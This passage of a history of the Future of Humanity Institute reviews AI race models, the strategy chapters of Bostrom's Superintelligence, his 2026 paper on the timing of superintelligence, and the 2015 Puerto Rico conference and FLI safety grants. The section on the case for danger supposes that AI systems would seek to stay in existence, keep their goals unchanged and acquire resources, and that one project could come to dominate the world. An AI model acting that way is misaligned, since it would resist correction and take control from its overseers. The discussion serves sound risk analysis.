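Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed part of the information result: teams that know nothing are never worse off than teams with private information. But they found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, which in the case they plotted meant m above 6. In less decisive races, a state gains less by cutting safety against a close rival, and states that find themselves far apart have little reason to compete. GovAI, which began as FHI's governance programme, published an earlier draft of this correction as *Information Hazards in Races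 for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races become more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause harm too. In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety affects the risk. When the loser's safety also matters, each state bears the full burden of its own caution but receives only part of the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the effects of information with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed the race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival and sped up the American satellite programme. These cases are weak evidence that the model is right, because they were picked to explain it and because rushing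 to build missiles is not quite the same as skipping safety tests.

### Races that unfold over time

Teams that choose only once cannot watch a rival and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows as that firm moves further above it.

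If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the firms hold back, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both patterns are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three zones in a different game. When players must choose between always safe and always unsafe development, unsafe play is the only equilibrium if its chance of ending in disaster is below about 52%. Safe play is the only equilibrium above about 92%, and both are possible in between. The percentages depend on that game's payoffs, but the pattern conflicts with the 2013 report's view that teams can escape a slide into racing only through agreement. Fear of disaster can be enough to prevent a race if it is strong and the firms can react to each other.

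Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. When a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time before it releases a product, a longer delay lets it build a bigger lead before its rival responds and makes it harder to keep both firms at a safe pace. Teams in the 2013 model could use information only to calculate how much risk to take, but firms in a continuing race can use it to notice that a rival has broken an understanding, so knowing more about each other can make them safer.

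The modelled firms are better informed and more calculating than real ones. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as government leaders and company executives while advanced AI arrives, provides some evidence of how people behave. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led its design at a workshop at FHI in 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), six years of play supported the worry that runaway competition leads to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But the designers already had that worry when they wrote the rules, so the game is more useful for teaching people about the risk than for testing whether the worry is justified.

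### The number of competitors

The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous has held up best. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The 2013 model could not be used to study the decision to take part, because its teams had no choice about entering.

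Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. He separates two causes, the contest for a commercial prize and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. In his main scenario, three labs get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

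These figures are much less solid than they look. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that his labs would put half their computing power into research. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model, which describes the forces that could explain that speed and how a rule might change it.

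Gan argues that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two teams with known and equal capabilities drop all their precautions. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model could get ahead by cutting safety, even when everyone knew everyone's skill. In Gan's ideal case, any advance immediately belongs to all the labs, so no lab can get ahead. He notes that real releases come late and leave some research out, and that foreign rivals can use them. That last problem is closer to the worry about openness that Bostrom later raised at the new Oxford–Cambridge centre.

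### Using the model to make policy

No one has measured µ or e for any real group of AI developers, and the risk in the table above ranges from zero to 83% depending on their values, so a minister could not use the model to estimate the probability of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues claimed only that it "may be of use in planning and regulating" AI, and their suggestions were about the direction in which to change these values. They proposed putting research into technical approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. To reduce enmity, they suggested building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects. Bostrom made a similar case for collaboration in his 2014 book.

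Later models support merging projects, at least where safety is the only concern. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation, commitment devices and a cautious public project among the policies that can help in some environments. The later models give less support to the 2013 result that favored keeping capabilities secret. An official who acted on that result could have made the race more dangerous if luck matters in AI research or the race lasts for years, and both seem likely.

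The report's model did not include a regulator, and in a LessWrong discussion titled *AI arms race*, from around 2017, a reader suggested to Armstrong that it should. In the two-team example, a rule that forced both teams to take full safety precautions would double their expected payoffs, so both would have reason to welcome it. University of Chicago researchers now similarly conclude that real companies may ask for regulation because it would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

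The models differ on how much a single company can do. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that they slow down only part of the way, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model the labs race as fast as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more resources into safety. But even if every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

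Thirteen years after the report, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still described loss of control over AI as the less familiar danger of an arms race, one that policymakers needed to recognise. The model had more influence among academics. Emery-Xu and colleagues built directly on it, and economists at leading American universities cite it in their work on AI races.

That is some evidence that a paper can build a field, because a formal model gave others something definite to correct, but it does not show that the field needed FHI. Economists had been modelling races for new technologies since the 1970s, and Fudenberg himself co-wrote one of the standard papers in 1983. Once AI companies were openly racing, economists might well have added the risk of a shared disaster to their models. FHI's contribution was to do this in 2013, before most of them had a reason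 to.

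## The strategy argument in Superintelligence (2014)

The race model covered one way AI developers might cause a disaster. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom took on the larger question of what people who fear advanced AI should do about it. He spent most of the book on how such machines might arise and why they would be hard to control, and left strategy to the last two of its fifteen chapters. Katja Grace, who ran the research project AI Impacts, led an online discussion of the book, the *Superintelligence reading group*, and scheduled those two chapters for 4 of its 29 weeks.

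### How a chapter became a book

*Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of the book on existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. Sandberg recalls that the study group that discussed Bostrom's drafts also produced parallel research papers. Ough describes an unusually sheltered workplace, where staff did not have to teach and the pressure to publish in the traditional way was easing. Around 2011 the institute moved to larger rooms in Littlegate House, with a central room full of whiteboards where notes on a shared problem could stay up for weeks. Bostrom took about five years to finish the book, which would have been hard to justify at a pressure group that had to show its supporters results.

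The book opens with an unfinished fable in which some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, warns that they should learn to tame owls first, but most of the flock sets off anyway. The few who stay behind find owl-taming very difficult, partly because they have no owl to practise on. The strategy chapters discuss how to give the people working on the equivalent problem with AI more time, and who should join them.

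### The case for danger

Bostrom's argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is true, a very intelligent machine won't necessarily share human goals. He adds the claim of instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the whole Earth into computing equipment.

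The danger also depends on the speed of the takeoff, Bostrom's term for the passage from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence. That speed equals the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially, but if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Bostrom thought a takeoff of days or months more likely than one of decades. The first project to go through a fast takeoff might gain a large enough lead to dominate the world, so people would have to solve the control problem beforehand.

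Philosophers have questioned each part of this case. Müller, who had organised FHI's AI conferences, and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could outdo humanity at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while orthogonality holds only for skill at reaching goals one already has. The book partly answers this objection, since Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a machine with superhuman skill of that kind could be dangerous without ever questioning its goals. David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubted that growth would be explosive, because he expects good ideas to become harder to find, which would raise the difficulty term in Bostrom's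 formula.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a more practical objection in a 2026 essay. He wrote that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how easily clean-sounding stories about these systems turn out to be wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds for expecting unaligned superintelligence to be less dangerous, he should set them out in detail. The argument in the strategy chapters requires only a substantial chance that the case for danger is right.

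### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom thought it unrealistic to expect that nobody would ever build superintelligence, though his argument might convince a reader that nobody should. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea to several of his works, including a 2009 paper.

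The conjecture resembles an argument that scientists often use against cuts to risky research, that if a technology is feasible, someone will develop it anyway. Bostrom pointed out that people almost never use this argument when a government proposes to spend more. If funding made no difference, increasing it would be as pointless as cutting it. He concluded that policy does make a difference, mainly to when a technology arrives, who develops it, and what else exists by then.

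The conjecture therefore does not show that slowing AI is infeasible. It sets no date, and "eventually" can be a long time. Hot air was lifting paper lanterns before the year 200, but the first manned balloon did not fly until 1783. The conjecture also applies only if development efforts continue. It counts against a plan to give up a technology permanently while research goes on elsewhere, but it is compatible with a delay of ten or fifty years.

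Bostrom gave a separate argument against bans in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology could be fatal. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, one of whom is bound to set it off. The reviewer at Fourmilab was slightly less fatalistic. He counted deliberately giving up the technology among the few things that could prevent superintelligent machines in this century, along with a physical limit on computing and a social or economic collapse.

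Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found the 2002 argument too dismissive of partial bans, which can be worth having just as locks are, even though locks do not stop a determined burglar. He also argued that a technology's commercial potential can change. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, seem to have made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody built them. Monopolies can slow the spread of technology too. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought this might take well over a decade.

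These cases are good evidence that governments and the public can delay a technology for years. They do not rebut Bostrom's point about a single breach, since one secret project might be enough if the first superintelligence gains a decisive lead. Together, these arguments support using delay to gain time and count against treating a ban as a permanent solution.

### Differential technological development

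If people can change when technologies arrive but not whether they arrive, the order of arrival matters a great deal. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He restated the idea as a principle in 2014, with more emphasis on existential risk, and again in a 2019 paper, which the forum page *Differential technological development* quotes.

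Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and others made the idea more specific in *Differential Technology Development* (2025) by applying it to one risk at a time. A government might delay or halt a technology that increases the risk, and advance three kinds of technology that reduce it: defences against the risky technology, measures that make it safer, and substitutes for it.

The principle's weakness is that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies with wide potential to reduce risk, though many people regard it as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think the answer in a given case is obvious, yet disagree about what it is. He recommended regular reassessment by independent people.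 This would help, but it gives a funder little guidance at the outset.

AI safety research has the same ambiguity. Ough writes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They developed it to make AI do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful as products, which gave companies more reason to build bigger ones.

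In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology, an argument he repeated in 2003. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. In 2014 Bostrom still thought it better for superintelligence to arrive before other very dangerous technologies, but he gave much more weight to the time needed to solve the control problem. Early arrival would avoid some risks but make the transition to superintelligence more dangerous, so he needed a way to compare the two effects.

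### State risks and transition risks

A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a certain situation. For example, the longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A transition risk, which the book calls a "step risk", comes from making a particular change and ends once the change is complete. Moving faster reduces state risks but does not automatically reduce a transition risk, since running through a minefield does not make someone safer in proportion to their speed.

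A small example shows how the two trade off. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing extinction if people built it today, and that safety research cuts this chance by a twentieth each year, to 19% after one year and about 18% after two. Suppose also that everything else has a constant yearly chance s of causing extinction, which a successful superintelligence would remove. If people wait t years, humanity's chance of surviving both risks is

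(1 − s)^t × (1 − 0.2 × 0.95^t).

| Yearly state risk (s) | Survival if built now | Survival after 10 years' wait | Best wait | Survival after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 87% | 46 years | 94% |
| 1% | 80% | 79.6% | 4 years | 80.4% |
| 2% | 80% | 72% | None | 80% |

Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research adds more to the chance of survival than the year's state risk takes away. Waiting one year raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 81% if the state risk is 0.1%, but lowers it to about 79% if the state risk is 2%.

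Bostrom judged that the existential state risks of the present world were low, and that most of the danger in the coming century lay in transitions such as the arrival of superintelligence. The argument for taking more time depends heavily on that judgement. It also depends on people using the time well, since if safety research made no progress, waiting would only add state risk.

In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace's summary of part of chapter 14, a reader named Kenzi Amodei challenges the judgement. Amodei argues that astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no civilisations spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring species must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, it is probably something other than AI, because a runaway superintelligence that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Other dangers would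 then be larger, and come sooner, than Bostrom thought.

Another reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising space. A third thought the known risks were not deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. Nobody knows how likely life is to begin, so the lack of any sign of other civilisations can support either conclusion.

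In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a different case for speed. The table holds the yearly state risk constant, but in reality it changes with technology. They argue that a society which grows faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and that it will give up more consumption for safety as it becomes richer. Faster growth can reduce the total risk even if it raises the risk in the near term. The argument works best for dangers that build up over time. A transition that goes wrong because nobody had solved the control problem is a different kind of danger, which they treat separately.

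### Faster hardware and brain emulation

Bostrom applied these ideas to computer hardware, which almost everyone regards as a benefit. He concluded that faster progress in hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term survival, for several reasons:

- Superintelligence would arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem.
- Developers could succeed by brute force, without understanding what they had built.
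- A large stock of unused computing power, or "hardware overhang", would make the takeoff faster once the right software existed, leaving less time to respond.
- It would be harder to contain an AI by limiting the hardware it could reach.
- Small projects, which he expected to be less careful, would have a better chance of winning.

Bostrom also saw some benefits. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one project ends up in charge, which would prevent a struggle between several superintelligences. Computers had also produced the internet, which helped people concerned about AI find each other, but he thought existing hardware was good enough for most such purposes. Kenzi Amodei was sceptical of this, arguing that people in the 1800s probably also thought they had enough machines, and that nobody then could have predicted what further progress would bring.

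The argument implies that if a government restrained AI software while chips kept improving, the hardware overhang would grow, and the eventual takeoff could be more dangerous than the one the government had postponed. Bostrom still lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong.

He was similarly doubtful about whole brain emulation, although FHI had published the roadmap for it in 2008. Emulations might be easier to predict than an artificial mind and might keep human values. But research on copying the brain could first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, and Bostrom thought this was probably worse than either alternative. He calls this tendency of work on one technology to produce another a technology coupling. Even if emulation came first, humanity might later face a second transition, from emulations to AI. He thought emulation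 would probably make the first transition less dangerous, but was unsure whether it would reduce the total danger of both.

Grace warned that many of these conclusions rest on long chains of detailed reasoning, any step of which could be wrong. Bostrom's arguments about hardware are among the less fragile, because several independent reasons support the same conclusion. His argument about emulation is a much weaker guide to action, because its conclusion reverses depending on how close together the two technologies would arrive and how well one expects people to handle the control problem.

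### Why concern for people now alive favours speed

All the reasoning above takes what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts future generations whether or not they come to exist. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he had turned this into a rule called maxipok, which says people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Because the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a tiny reduction in that risk would matter a great deal, and a delay of some decades would matter very little by comparison.

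A person-affecting perspective counts only people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. Nearly everyone alive today would otherwise die within a century, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing in time to save them, so they have a reason to want it soon, even at some risk. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2014, but in the book's last sentence he called reducing existential risk humanity's main moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

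Grace noticed that the person-affecting case for speed weakens as people's prospects improve. Once they have a fair chance of living very long lives, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should be more careful.

### The case for collaboration

Bostrom argues that collaboration would ease the race dynamic between AI projects. Projects that work together have less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. They can also share ideas about the control problem, and they are less likely to fight over who will win.

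Bostrom also argued for sharing the benefits of superintelligence. It could create so much wealth that a modest share would satisfy almost any ordinary human wish, so a group that took everything would gain little more than one that shared. Sharing is also easiest to agree on early, when nobody knows who will succeed. He proposed a common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply this principle through a "windfall clause", a promise to pay its shareholders normally up to some level of profit, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that among everyone. In 2020 FHI's governance researchers published a detailed legal version of the clause.

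In 2014, Bostrom suggested starting with a moral norm rather than an international treaty or a merged project, partly because formal cooperation at that stage might speed up AI. A norm avoids that danger, but without enforcement it gives a company little protection against a competitor who ignores it. At the time, a company could have made a promise about trillion-dollar profits in the distant future at almost no cost, but a promise to slow down would have cost it something immediately.

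### The priorities of the last chapter

In the final chapter, "Crunch time", Bostrom asks what to work on when it is unclear which policies would help. He starts from what he calls "philosophy with a deadline". He argues that a discovery is valuable because it makes knowledge available earlier than it otherwise would be. If superintelligence goes well, it will solve most problems in mathematics and philosophy far faster than people can, so thinkers could leave those problems to their successors and concentrate on ensuring that such successors exist.

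Bostrom looked for problems that are urgent, where extra effort makes a difference, and where success would be good under a wide range of assumptions. The last condition rules out many questions, such as whether to speed up brain emulation, where the answer depends on several disputed guesses and a wrong answer would do harm. He illustrated the problem with an argument that someone who fears a technology should want a large effort to build it to start immediately. If people will prepare seriously only after such an effort has begun, then starting early leaves more time for preparation, because the effort begins with more primitive tools and takes longer to succeed.

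Two activities met Bostrom's conditions. The first was strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could change the direction of policy as well as its details. The second was building capacity, which he described as a support base of people and donors who take the future seriously. Such a base can do research immediately and take on other tasks as they are identified. He also recommended technical work on AI safety and suggested that AI researchers publicly commit to safety and the common good.

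Bostrom wanted early donors to be astute and altruistic, because they could shape the field's culture before people with commercial interests arrived. He thought it could be worth giving up some short-term technical progress to recruit people who cared about safety and wanted the truth, since they would attract others like themselves.

Bostrom's criteria explain why he did not recommend campaigning for a law or a ban. A campaign needs a specific demand, and he did not think anyone knew enough to choose one. If the chosen policy turned out to be mistaken, the campaign's supporters would also be harder to redirect than researchers. This argument is the clearest statement of the reasoning behind FHI's academic route. The case for putting off specific demands weakens as strategists learn more, however, and Bostrom gave no test for deciding when they know enough.

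The claim that building capacity is good under most assumptions is also open to doubt. In 2015 a member of Grace's reading group worried that wider awareness would lead to more AI projects, including small and careless ones. Ough reports that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Later in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which became one of the leading competitors to build advanced AI. He might well have done so without the book, but an author who wants to recruit only careful people cannot control who reads a bestseller.

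### Bostrom on timing and pauses in 2026

Twelve years later Bostrom returned to the question of speed from the other perspective. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and compares the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400. If the choice is between launching now and never, a launch raises their life expectancy as long as

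(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that everyone dies. That holds for any x below about 97%.

The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most 33%.

People can also wait for safety to improve. In Bostrom's second model, the best waiting time in years is

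t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, launching at once is best.

With the numbers from the earlier example, a 20% risk that falls by a twentieth each year, it is best under the formula to launch immediately. Waiting one year cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years, until the risk has fallen to 32%. From the impersonal perspective, the same 20% risk justified a wait of 46 years when the state risk was 0.1%. The answers differ, although the facts are the same, because the first calculation counts individual deaths as a harm of waiting and the second counts only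 the extinction of the species.

Bostrom added several refinements, such as valuing distant years less, which usually lengthens the best wait, and giving priority to the worst off, which usually shortens it. The most important refinement for policy separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first study the actual system and use it to help them. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

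Bostrom warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Enforcement might require a powerful apparatus of control, and an unheeded warning could discredit the people who gave it. He did see possible benefits in calls for a pause, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

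Bostrom thought the best kind of pause was one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he noted that the leading companies are only months apart, which leaves little time for one. He considered a government moratorium more dangerous, and thought a strict worldwide ban carried a still greater risk of a permanent halt. However, he thought the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify the suspension.

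Häggström found the paper shocking coming from Bostrom, who had helped make existential risk a serious subject. He objected that Bostrom ignores future generations, although many living people care about them, and measures people's interests mainly by the length and quality of their lives. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He was also troubled that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström would require the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. He also fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations literally.

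Bostrom had anticipated part of this. He writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but set it aside for length and might never finish it. Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's priorities, but it does not affect the mathematics. The objection about consent is more fundamental because it applies to any calculation of when a few people should take a risk on behalf of everyone, including the impersonal calculations in the 2014 book.

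The 2026 paper also bears on the completion conjecture. One of the dangers Bostrom now lists is that a pause could become a permanent ban, so that the benefits of superintelligence never arrive. Under a strictly enforced global agreement, he writes, AI development could not continue anywhere. This is consistent with the conjecture, which applies only while development efforts continue. But in 2014 he thought humanity was very unlikely to manage lasting restraint, and by 2026 he thought it likely enough to count as a reason against some kinds of pause.

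## Dealings with AI researchers, 2014–2016

Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* by recommending technical research on AI safety and suggesting that AI researchers publicly commit to it. In 2014 few AI researchers had much reason to listen to a philosopher. FHI's conferences had mostly attracted people who already took general AI seriously.

### The reception of the book

The book reached far more people than FHI's papers had. It became a New York Times bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates joined Altman in praising it. Ough writes that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who had once had Bostrom as a lodger, was said to regard it as a "work of importance".

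By December the press was covering the subject heavily, which the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed to the book and to recent remarks by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. On whether readers should worry, it cited Müller and Bostrom's survey and reported that the world's top-cited AI scientists strongly expected high-level machine intelligence this century, although only 29 of those scientists had answered. FHI's survey had thus entered public debate two years before its formal publication.

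AI practitioners were harder to impress. Sandberg recalls that they doubted there was any real science to AI safety. They had some grounds for doubt, since nobody could experiment on a superintelligent machine and the book offered arguments rather than the theorems or repeatable tests an engineer would look for. FHI's staff regularly attended AI conferences and published there, partly to answer the sceptics and partly because the work interested them.

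### The Puerto Rico conference, January 2015

The largest step was a conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. FLI was an American non-profit founded in 2014, and its president was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The event was paid for by FLI, its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped to create Skype, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), FHI's sibling institute at Cambridge.

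The Puerto Rico conference had standing among AI researchers because leaders of their own field helped organise it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Stuart Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Horvitz and another member, Bart Selman of Cornell, had already chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

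FLI barred journalists from the conference, and nobody could share a participant's words without permission. It did not announce the conference until it was over, according to a LessWrong post from the time, *Slides online from The Future of AI*. The organisers wanted candid discussion, and the rules let company scientists talk about catastrophe without being quoted in the press. They also make it hard to find out who persuaded whom, and of what.

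The programme mixed near and distant concerns:

| Session | Speakers included |
|---|---|
| Overview | Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on human-level AI, Russell on the long term |
| The economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Creating human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, Musk |
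| Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck |

Only the last session, on the final morning, dealt with legislation, partly from the industry's point of view. The organisers pointed out that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, their makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths rather than thanks for the lives saved.

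The group photograph shows Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong, Dewey and Ord from FHI. It also shows Laurent Orseau, who soon wrote a paper with Armstrong; Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI; and Howie Lempel. According to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Lempel was investigating global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

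### The open letter

Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey drafted an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. FLI published them after the conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them DeepMind's founders and the president of AAAI. Anyone could sign the letter, and the number of signatories later passed 8,000.

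The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* called research on making AI systems robust and beneficial "both important and timely". Its signatories added that researchers could start at once on concrete problems in fields from computer security to economics and law. "Robust" meant roughly that a system should keep working as its designers intend, and "beneficial" that what it does should be good for society.

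The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 open letter did not ask any government to regulate AI or any company to slow down. The letter included law only as a subject for research. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence, leaving such topics to the attached document. Researchers who thought Bostrom entirely wrong could sign it in good conscience, as could those hoping for a grant. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers accepted safety as a legitimate topic, but weak evidence that they shared Bostrom's fears. A demand for regulation would have shown the public more about their views, but surely fewer of them would have signed it. FLI later published another open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

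### Musk's money and the 37 projects

Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI within days. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he explained. According to FLI, their agreement moved him to give. That can only be part of the reason, since he had spoken at the conference, was already an adviser to CSER and had been warning about AI for months. But the letter gave him a group of respectable scientists to fund.

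The Future of Life Institute invited proposals and received nearly 300. In July 2015 it named 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years and to keep $4 million for the areas that proved most promising. Open Philanthropy also contributed, and the programme's $11 million total suggests that it gave about $1 million.

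The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* calls the programme the first peer-reviewed one for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial, and puts first-round awards at $6.5 million. Peer review mattered because the subject's scientific standing was in doubt, and it let university departments treat a safety grant like any other.

FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, most of it the $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre. Without the centre, the average grant was only about $140,000. The recipients included past and present leaders of the field as well as researchers at the start of their careers:

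- Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, proposed algorithms that recognise when they face a situation their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, one of his predecessors, worked on systems that explain their decisions.
- Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to shape a system's behaviour by what a human operator would have done if consulted, so that nobody had to approve each decision.
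- Owain Evans, who joined FHI, studied how a machine could infer what people want from their choices, given that people procrastinate and make mistakes.
- Seth Baum proposed to model the routes to superintelligence and the effect of steps such as a government requirement for safety measures.

The funders defined the subject loosely. The list included a study of legal liability for autonomous systems and $69,000 for a meeting on AI and employment, whose organisers chose Washington so that policymakers would come. The programme was academic, but it thus spent a little on putting an issue on the national agenda.

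FLI announced the grants the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened. Tegmark told reporters that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues. FHI had the same problem. Although public fascination with killer robots helped sell Bostrom's book, it also reinforced many engineers' suspicion that the whole subject was fiction.

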